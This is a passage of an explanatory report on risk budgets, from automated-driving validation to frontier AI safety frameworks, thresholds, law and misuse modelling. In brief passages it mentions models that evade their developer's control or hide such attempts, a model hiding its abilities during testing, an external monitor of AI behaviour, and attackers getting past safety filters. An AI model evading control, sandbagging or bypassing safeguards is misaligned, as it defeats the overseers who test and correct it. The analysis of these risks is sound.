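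The accuracy of a simulated risk is also limited by the traffic data behind it. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) measured the resulting uncertainty in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* by testing a simple adaptive cruise control on scenarios from 63 hours of recorded driving. For vehicles cutting in, they estimated 0.009 crashes per hour if no human intervened, with a standard error of 75 per cent of the estimate. The shortage of recorded driving added more than ten times as much uncertainty to the crash probability as the limit of 10,000 simulation runs.

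A single event could change the result. Shortly before the 37th hour, the recording car, driving at 100 km/h, approached a vehicle travelling at 41 km/h, and the estimated risk for scenarios with slower vehicles ahead rose visibly. More simulations can't make up for rare situations missing from the recordings. The error margins also don't cover types of scenario that nobody recorded, a problem that de Gelder and Op den Camp leave open.

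### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, judges each new version of its system by twelve criteria rather than comparing the sum of all risks with one total budget. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a complete numerical total of the risks from all sources is "not currently achievable". Some of the criteria compare the system with human drivers, for example on the predicted rate of collisions per million miles at each level of severity. Others cover traffic rules, cars that stop where they shouldn't, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cyberattacks, and whether engineers have completed their safety analyses.

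Each criterion has its own target, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before an evaluation begins. A committee of senior staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion automatically outweighs the others, although Waymo has sometimes blocked or restricted a deployment because of a single event.

This approach can cover dangers whose frequency can't be credibly estimated, such as cyberattacks, which a numerical budget tends to leave out, but it makes the decision harder to check. Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, and because the criteria have no common unit, an outsider can't tell how poor a result on one the board would accept if the rest were good. BMW's sum is easier to challenge because anyone with the data can dispute a particular factor.

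Waymo also controls risk by limiting exposure. When the board approves a version, it sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, divides it among cities and introduces the version in stages. Suppose a version has driven 1 million hours without a serious injury. Under the 3/n rule, its rate is probably below 3 per million hours. If the company allows another 100,000 hours before the next review, it should expect at most 0.3 serious injuries, compared with up to 30 if it allows 10 million hours.

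### Counting events in service

Once the vehicles are on the road, the operator can count events against each share. This works reasonably well for common events, although chance can cause false alarms, as on the railways. Suppose a share permits five events a year and the operator raises an alarm at ten. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, there will be a false alarm in about 3 per cent of years. The alarm is also slow, because if the true rate doubles to ten a year, there is a 46 per cent chance that the first year will pass without an alarm.

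It is harder to show that a share is kept when the events it covers are rare. If a share permits one death in ten years and the true rate is ten times higher, the operator will wait a year on average for the first death. That death alone would be only weak evidence that the true rate is too high, since the chance of at least one death in a year is almost 10 per cent even at the permitted rate.

Precursor events provide an earlier warning. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, used near-collisions to estimate how often real collisions would happen. The method, extreme value theory, fits a curve to the most extreme observations and extends it to events not yet observed. Suppose that in a million hours, cars come within one second of an unavoidable collision 1,000 times, and within half a second 100 times. If the count keeps falling tenfold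 with each half second, a collision will become unavoidable about 10 times in a million hours. Closeness to an unavoidable collision was also the measure that worked best in the thesis.

Åsljung then compared this kind of fleet monitor with counting collisions, in a hypothetical case where a company releases an unsafe function. The monitor significantly reduced people's exposure to risk from the release. However, it works only for collisions that develop in the same way as the near-collisions. If a car never detects a pedestrian, its record of near-collisions may contain no warning, so the operator still has to count actual collisions.

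BMW watches for another precursor, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver hasn't taken over when asked. Frequent stops of this kind can be dangerous. Werling and colleagues describe a team that analyses every such stop across the fleet around the clock.

### When a share is overspent

When incidents exceed their share, the quickest response is to reduce exposure. Under BMW's framework, the company can switch the system off on a stretch of road where stops cluster unexpectedly. Waymo can suspend part or all of its service. A milder option is for the operator to use the run-time driving limits described earlier to slow the cars wherever the events occur.

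A permanent fix usually means new software, so the company must decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much worse it makes the program. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure that results from it. If a company has 300 million hours of evidence for a share of 10⁻⁸ and then changes the braking software, a strict analyst would restart the count at zero. Waymo instead keeps some data from earlier versions, where they remain relevant to how the new one behaves. This is reasonable for a small change, but someone has to judge which data are relevant, and the company has an interest in the answer.

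### Moving unused budget

The operator may also want to cover the excess with budget that another incident type has not used. Werling and colleagues give each scenario a provisional share and expect to shift budget between scenarios during development, though only within limits. In service, such a transfer is riskier because the other type's low incident count may be due to chance.

Suppose ten incident types each have a share of six events a year, and each averages exactly six. The chance that a particular type has three or fewer events in a year is 15 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 80 per cent. A manager who looks for spare budget after seeing the results will therefore usually seem to find some, even when none exists. If the manager moves three events' worth of budget from a type that had three events to one that exceeded its share, and the first type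 returns to six the next year, the total will exceed its limit.

A rule written beforehand can prevent this by letting the operator transfer only budget that the evidence shows is spare. Three events in a year are consistent with a true rate of up to 7.8, which is above the share of six, so the operator could transfer none of it. With no events, the upper bound would be 3, and the operator could transfer half of the share.

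The rule should also state which transfers are never allowed, such as from car occupants to pedestrians, and how much evidence teams must collect again for an incident type after a software update. It should assign these decisions to someone outside the teams concerned, because a team that has exceeded its share has an incentive to argue that another team's share is too large.

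## How acceptable AI risk is set today

The companies that develop the most capable AI models publish capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they commit to adding safeguards, but they don't publish a total risk budget. These commitments are part of safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish such frameworks. By late 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and six had not.

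### What a capability threshold measures

Thresholds differ between domains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers four domains and sorts models into three tiers in most of them.

| Domain | What a model in the highest tier can do |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack by itself |
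| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined |
| Loss of control | Outperform leading experts on most complex projects, work unsupervised for long periods and hide attempts to evade control |

OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Ordinary AI failures, such as wrong medical advice to one patient, have no tier.

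In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its older Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many kinds of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The finding required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, but the threshold doesn't set how many successful attacks a year would be acceptable with those safeguards in place.

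The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between two thresholds. An enabling capability threshold identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold determines whether a model with that ability is safe enough to release with those safeguards in place. A limit on risk would belong in the deployment threshold.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, criticise developers for using a model's capability as a stand-in for risk. This captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors, such as who wants to attack and what resources they have. If ten times as many people try to misuse a model, the risk rises even though its capability stays the same. In HSE's terms, a capability threshold grades the hazard, like rating a petrol tank by its size while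 ignoring how many people live nearby.

### Deriving a threshold from a limit on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should first decide how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. The developer would use this limit to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those when deciding what to release.

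The argument for starting with risk is that risk is what people care about. A common measure of harm also lets a company compare what it spends on different dangers, and a limit fixed in advance makes it harder to rationalise a release that the company already wants. The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, which is why Koessler and colleagues keep capability thresholds for everyday decisions. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set those thresholds.

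An invented example shows how the derivation could work. Suppose a developer will tolerate one additional biological attack in 1,000 years because of its model. It expects 20 groups a year to seek the model's help and its safeguards to stop 99 per cent of them, so an average of 0.2 groups a year get help. The model may then raise a group's chance of success by at most

0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. To test this, the developer could ask volunteers to attempt a harmless version of the task with the model's help. Even if none succeeded, the 3/n rule would require about 600 volunteers to show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 0.5 per cent. If 100 groups a year sought help instead of 20, the limit would fall to a tenth of a percentage point and the test would need 3,000 volunteers.

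The number of groups is a guess, so the threshold is uncertain too. But a developer that picks a capability threshold directly also accepts some risk, and nobody else can see which guesses it made. If the developer wrote down the calculation, an intelligence agency that expected 100 groups could at least object to the figure of 20.

### What the published frameworks commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The weighted averages ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

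Companies scored especially low on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10.

Most frameworks describe the harm they aim to prevent. Meta lists outcomes for each domain, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the twelve frameworks defines its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

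These descriptions give no probability, so they permit very different levels of risk. A company that tolerates an attack with 100 deaths once in 100 years accepts a thousand times as much risk as one that tolerates it once in 100,000 years, and both could adopt xAI's wording. For comparison, HSE's line for chemical sites allows an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years.

The scores cover only what the frameworks contain. A company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests, or may fail to keep its promises. A framework can score well with a threshold set far too high, because SaferAI checked whether commitments existed, not whether they were good. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

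Scores are low partly because companies have not adopted what others already do. A framework that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

Some revisions have made the commitments less precise. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. The third, from September 2025, refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. xAI had specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI didn't explain the change, and the timing raises the suspicion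 that it removed the thresholds to suit the model, though it doesn't prove this.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, came too late for SaferAI to score. It removed the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation of the change.

OpenAI's 2026 framework comes closer to setting a limit on risk. The company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm in every domain except manipulation, and it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But the section on accepting risk doesn't state a maximum probability for any domain. OpenAI instead makes the decision through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. As a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

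In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. There is also no published risk limit for AI, so a developer has to choose the standard as well as supply the evidence, whereas a nuclear operator can compare its estimate with ONR's figures.

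### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code, finalized in July 2025, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for the main systemic risks, explain how they decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, and allow a safety margin.

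The Code's requirement to judge overall risk is the closest current AI rules come to a total risk budget, but the Code sets no figure for it. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, describes a review of the tiers for each category but gives no rule for combining the results. How to treat a model that falls just short of the highest tier in several categories is therefore a matter of judgement.

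California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's legislature set the threshold at 100 people when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

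California's definition works like a consequence class without a frequency limit. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks, but it doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. It also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. A chatbot whose bad advice killed 1,000 people a year, one at a time, would not meet the threshold of 50 deaths in one incident.

OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. The framework it wrote for the new laws sets a threshold of 50 deaths, while its Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of people. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would exceed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

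Under SB 53, a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fine gives developers a reason to avoid numerical risk limits, because a court could test a promise to keep the risk of a major attack below 1 in 10,000 a year more easily than a promise to keep it "acceptable". Unless the law also requires a figure, the most cautious legal advice may be to leave it out.

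### When the baseline rises

Many developers assess marginal risk, which is how much a model increases risk over some baseline. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, because it isolates what the AI adds. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

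The baseline matters as much as the size of the permitted increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The paper finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

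Suppose each release may raise the risk of a catastrophic attack by up to 10 per cent compared with the models already on the market. If 24 releases in a row use the full allowance, the risk becomes

1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8

times what it was at the start, although every release passed. If the rule were a total increase of at most 50 per cent over a fixed starting point, the fifth release would fail.

Some thresholds have a fixed baseline. For its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so later models can't raise the baseline. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that a developer with a fixed baseline may lose ground to competitors with weaker safeguards.

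*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the frameworks of at least six developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic would also urge the US government to regulate. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause, in which OpenAI promised to stay more protective than the competitor and to announce the change.

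The reasoning is plausible for a determined attacker, who can use the competitor's model instead. Even then, the developer has to judge correctly that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have enough information to make these judgments, because companies struggle to assess even their own models and competitors keep some safeguards secret.

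The reasoning fails for accidents. Suppose two companies have 100 million users each, and their chatbots seriously harm one user in a million every year. One company relaxes its safeguards, and its victims rise from 100 a year to 1,000. If the other company follows, it harms 900 more of its own users, and the total rises from 1,100 to 2,000. The first company's mistake would not have made any of those 900 people safer.

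GAMAB, the railway principle, allows comparison only with a system whose risk people already accept, which excludes a competitor's model with weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies could also compare their models with those competitors are expected to release, each could justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

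A fixed baseline for each release would not solve the whole problem. If 20 developers were each allowed to add 50 per cent of the 2023 level, and their contributions added up, the total risk could rise to eleven times that level. HSE had the same difficulty when it had a limit for each reactor but no fixed number of reactors. A cap on the total would require somebody with authority over all the developers to divide the allowance among them.

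### Proposals for an AI risk budget

The criteria behind SaferAI's scores come from a 2025 framework by Campos and colleagues, who drew on nuclear power, aviation and banking. A developer would first set a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, then turn it into pairs of thresholds. Each pair would specify how strong the safeguards must be once a model reaches a certain ability. The developer would have to show through risk modelling that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance.

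This resembles BMW's method of working backwards from an injury budget to how often a car may react wrongly. AI developers have adopted parts of it, such as tiers of ability linked to security measures. But no framework in SaferAI's evaluation scored above 50 per cent on justifying its pairs, and none contained a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99 per cent of attempts to bypass them.

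The approach also does not divide up a total risk budget. SaferAI's criteria include a tolerance for each risk domain, which could be in dollars for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons. Adding these tolerances together would require putting a dollar value on a death.

Koessler and colleagues discuss how the US combined separate risk limits for rocket launches into one. The FAA used to limit expected public casualties to 30 per million launches for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 it replaced these with a single limit of 100 per million launches for all three combined, close to the old sum of 90. A launch with 80 expected casualties per million launches from debris and 5 from each of the other hazards would have failed the old debris limit but meets the new combined limit. The change was simple because all three limits already used the same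 unit and one operator was responsible for all three hazards.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose an explicit budget for a deployed AI system. They define risk, R, as expected harm: the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes. They divide it among the system's data (D), hardware (H) and model (M):

R ≈ R_D + R_H + R_M.

Each component has a limit, and the three limits add up to the total budget:

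B = B_D + B_H + B_M.

A separate program monitors the AI system's inputs and outputs, without access to its internal workings. When the system's behaviour differs from what the monitor predicted, the monitor estimates which component is responsible: the data, the computing power or the model. It can then restrict the system's use of any of these. The aim is to keep all three within their limits over a chosen period with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure.

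Dividing risk by component is more useful when each component causes harm on its own, as when a hardware fault corrupts an otherwise correct answer, than when several components cause harm together. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses because its data contain a wrong table and its model fails to check doses against the patient's weight. The expected harm is 6 units, and correcting either fault would prevent all of it. Assigning 3 units to the data and 3 to the model gives the right total but wrongly implies that correcting the table would prevent only half of the harm.

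Banerjee and Raju call their split a restricted first approximation and do not claim that it identifies separate causes. They suggest that further components could represent human oversight, external tools, the setting of use and interactions between AI systems. These may matter more than the original three for misuse, since the same model, data and hardware are more dangerous when a criminal uses them.

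Because the budget limits expected harm, it also merges all levels of severity, so it can't tell frequent small accidents from a rare catastrophe.

The rarest harms are the hardest to monitor. The monitor can only estimate the true risk, and Banerjee and Raju's mathematical guarantees depend on those estimates being accurate and on effective interventions being available. They propose to train the monitor on controlled experiments, simulations, audits and past incidents. This may help it detect a deteriorating data source, but for catastrophes that have not yet happened, there are no past incidents to train it on.

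Banerjee and Raju support the method with theorems and an illustrative example, but their list of contributions doesn't include a trial on a deployed system. They leave users of the method to set the size of the budget. Since each budget covers a single AI system, the total permitted harm would grow with the number of systems in use.

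## Shares for AI failures and misuse

The method that Warg and colleagues proposed for automated cars can be adapted to AI. Each consequence class has a yearly limit, and each kind of incident receives a share of that limit. The limits, shares and fractions in the norm below are invented and don't indicate how much harm from AI is tolerable. Some uses would have no budget. Banerjee and Raju point out that an organisation has to check whether a use is permitted before it sets a budget, since the EU's AI Act bans certain systems.

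### An invented norm

Class A is serious but nonfatal harm to one person. Class B is an incident that kills 1 to 49 people. Class C is an incident that kills 50 or more people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which is close to California's legal definition of a catastrophe. An incident that injures 200 people and kills nobody fits none of these, so a real norm would need more classes.

The limits for all developers together are 10,000 class A incidents and 10 class B incidents a year. AI failures are allotted 8,000 incidents and misuse 1,500. In both cases, 99.9 per cent of incidents are class A and 0.1 per cent are class B.

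| | Incidents a year | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failures | 8,000 | 7,992 | 8 |
| Misuse | 1,500 | 1,498.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 9,500 | 9,490.5 | 9.5 |
| Limit | – | 10,000 | 10 |

Both totals are within their limits, but class B is only half an incident below its limit of 10. If 0.2 per cent of misuse incidents were fatal instead of 0.1, the class B total would be 11. One year of records could not show which fraction is right, because the expected number of fatal misuse incidents is only 1.5 at the lower fraction and 3 at the higher. Even if the fractions in the table were exact, the class B count would exceed 10 by chance in more than one year in three.

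Class C needs a different treatment. Its limit is 10⁻³ a year for all developers, and AI failures get a tenth of that, 10⁻⁴. To derive this share from a contribution fraction, an analyst would have to show that at most

10⁻⁴ / 8,000 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁸

of all failures end in a catastrophe, or 1 in 80 million. At 8,000 failures a year, it would take 10,000 years to collect that many. The norm therefore gives each kind of risk a direct share of the class C limit. The table assumes five developers with equal shares.

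| Share of the class C limit | Per year | Once in |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 10⁻³ | 1,000 years |
| One developer (a fifth) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 years |
| Its AI failures (10%) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 years |
| Its misuse (60%) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,300 years |
| Its loss of control (30%) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,700 years |
| Cyberattacks (half of its misuse share) | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16,700 years |

If people make 1,000 attempts a year to use one developer's models for a cyberattack of this size, each attempt may succeed with a probability of at most

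6 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁸.

By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 50 million trials without a success to show this directly. It could instead work backwards, as BMW does. For a catastrophe to happen, the safeguards have to fail, the attacker has to turn the model's help into a working attack, the defenders have to miss it, and the damage has to exceed $1 billion. If each of the last three has a probability of 1 in 100, the safeguards may fail in up to

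6 × 10⁻⁸ / (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100) = 0.06

of attempts. Fifty tests without a failure would be enough to show that. The number of trials has fallen by a factor of a million, and the whole reduction comes from three guesses about attackers and defenders.

### What to count failures against

A limit of 8,000 failures a year stays the same however much people use AI, but engineers who test a model need a rate. Say that 1 billion people each have 500 conversations a year with an AI system. The limit is then

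8,000 / 1 billion = 8 × 10⁻⁶ per user-year

8,000 / 500 billion = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per conversation.

If every user has twice as many conversations, the limit per conversation permits 16,000 failures a year. The limit per user-year still permits 8,000, so the failure rate per conversation has to halve.

Conversations also vary too much to make a good unit, from a question about a recipe to six hours with a companion chatbot. Tasks seem more natural for agents, which carry out work by themselves, but they can range from renaming a file to running a company's payroll. Counting irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, would probably track the danger better.

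Risk per user-year leaves out people who never use the system, such as a patient whose doctor relies on a faulty AI summary. For them, the relevant figure is risk per inhabitant. The simplest solution is to fix the yearly total, let each team convert it into a unit it can test, and repeat the conversion as use grows.

### What incident reports can show

Someone then has to count the incidents, but AI-specific incident reports are still too scarce for robust statistics, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Old reports may also reveal little about new models. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues expect the reports required by the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 to become a valuable source of incident data.

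More reports will not solve the problem if some kinds of harm are much more likely to be reported than others. Suppose that 1 in 20 class A failures leads to a report, but every fatal one does. If the norm's figures were exactly right, the records would contain about 400 class A failures and 8 fatal ones. The fatal fraction would appear to be 2 per cent, twenty times its true value. A publicity campaign that encouraged people to report harm would make failures appear to rise suddenly.

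The short life of AI models makes this harder. Eight fatal failures a year among five developers averages 1.6 per developer. If a developer replaces its model twice a year, each version causes an average of 0.8 fatal failures while in use. Most of the evidence about fatal failures will therefore concern models that are no longer in use.

### Average and consistent performance

Pre-release tests can supply some of the missing evidence, but their scores are usually averages. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measured consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant correctly on every try, the same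 five averaged 85.8 per cent.

These figures also suggest that errors cluster. With four variants and four tries at each, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time and erred at random would get all 16 answers right in only

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61 per cent

of families. The measured figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in fewer families. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text.

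Clustering changes who suffers from errors but not their average frequency. A technician who uses AI to read gauges from photographs may encounter many more errors than a translator, although each counts as one user-year. Clustering also makes asking the model again a weaker safeguard, because the model will often repeat the mistake.

The error rates can't be used directly in the norm. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so errors are probably more common than in ordinary use, and some errors, such as miscounting mugs, are harmless. Even if only 1 conversation in 1,000 contained an error, the limit of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per conversation would allow serious harm from about 1 error in 60,000. Whether an error causes harm depends largely on what people do with the answer, so tests of the model alone can't show that a developer keeps to its share.

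### Why attackers don't behave like faults

Attackers choose what to do and react to safeguards, but giving misuse a share of the risk budget assumes that attacks occur at a stable rate, as brake faults do.

Attackers who find one route closed can move to another, whereas a new valve on one petrol tank does not make the next tank overflow more often. Suppose 300 attackers a year can take either of two routes, which succeed 1 time in 100 and 1 time in 200. All of them choose the easier route, and three succeed on average. If the developer closes that route, a calculation with fixed attack frequencies gives zero successful attacks, because it assumes that nobody will start using the other one. In fact all 300 switch and 1.5 succeed on average, so the fix prevents half as many successful attacks as calculated. Strengthening the harder route first would have prevented none, since all the attackers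 were using the easier one.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If somebody makes 100 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer attempts. Once anyone publishes a method that works, the chance of getting past the filter may jump from almost zero to almost one for everybody who copies it. Fifty million earlier trials without a success would then be weak evidence that the filter is safe, because the 3/n rule assumes that the success rate stays constant.

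The backward calculation has a related flaw. The people who get past the safeguards are likely to be skilled, and therefore better at the later steps too. If their chance of completing each of those steps were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, an attempt would be 1,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the share allows.

Shares for individual developers fail in the same way when attackers can move between models. Suppose all five developers in the norm receive 1,000 attempts a year and just keep to 6 × 10⁻⁸ per attempt, so their combined risk of a catastrophic cyberattack is 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. One of them then releases a model on which attempts are 100 times as likely to succeed. If all the attackers move there, the combined risk becomes

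5,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.03 per year,

which is 100 times the total allowed. The other four developers would have no attempts against their models and would look safer than ever. Developers recognise this dependence. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's framework, according to which its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. That is an argument for a minimum standard of safeguards that applies to every developer, whatever share each one has.

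The list of misuse types is another weak point. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Adding an "other" type would make the list formally complete, as it does for cars, but with AI the unforeseen incidents include new kinds of misuse that people are deliberately trying to invent.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

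Even after an attack, the norm needs a rule for how much of the harm to attribute to AI. One option is to attribute only the counterfactual harm, which marginal risk measures. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 2 per cent chance of success alone and a 3 per cent chance with a model's help. On average, 30 succeed instead of 20, so the model adds 10 successful attacks, but nobody can tell which 10 of the 30 they were. A car maker can count collisions one by one, but counterfactual harm has to be estimated from controlled trials or from changes in the overall trend.

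This measure fails when several developers are involved. If two developers' models would have helped the attacker equally well, removing either one would not have prevented the attack, so both developers can claim they added no harm. If the attacker needed one model to find a weakness and the other to exploit it, removing either would have prevented the attack, so the measure counts the attack twice, once for each developer.

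A better rule would use a pre-AI baseline, count each additional attack once, and divide it among the developers whose models the attacker used. The developers' shares would then add up to the correct total. The split can be unfair, because a developer with strong safeguards may be assigned as large a share as one with none.

AI failures have shared causes too. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, a nurse copies it and a pharmacist overlooks it, the hospital and the developer may both count the incident. The norm also ignores benefits. A medical chatbot that harmed 9,000 people a year and saved 90,000 would exceed the entire share for failures, although it would easily pass a test of positive risk balance.

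### Estimating misuse from its parts

When there is no usable record of attacks, analysts can estimate the factors that produce them. The method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every necessary step succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
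3. Estimate these factors without AI, using past cases and statistics.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a given benchmark task were the hardest one the model could solve.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that gives a range for the yearly harm.

In cybersecurity, the first step produced 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and the team selected a few of them. To test its review process, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, and the expert objected to all three. The main constraint is the experts' time, because a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field. For this reason, the team also used language models to simulate experts.

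*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. In seven, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. The increase came from all four factors, so a developer that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss part of it. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

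The method can also help a regulator divide a budget by translating a general limit into a limit for each scenario, then working out how strong the safeguards have to be. It does not provide an estimate of total risk. Murray and colleagues found that credible estimates required very detailed scenarios, which covered less of the overall risk.

Some of the method's simplifications matter particularly for misuse. It does not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers. If a new model doubles that chance and this attracts three times as many attackers, successful attacks rise sixfold, but an analyst who held the number of attackers fixed would expect them only to double. The method also tends to underestimate harm when much of it comes from rare, enormous attacks, and its designers recommend modelling those separately. If a model hid its abilities during testing, the estimates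 would be too low in every scenario.

### A sum over cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues used the same approach in July 2026 to look for thresholds that all developers could share. For each attack pathway, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm expected without AI. They added up the results and multiplied the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model.

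Their example is a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Phishing shows how the sum works. Without AI, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. AI adds 20 per cent more attempts, and 12 per cent of the additional ones succeed:

80 million × 0.2 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

Over ten pathways, the additional harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through the developer's servers.

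| Release | Factor | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, which anyone can download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

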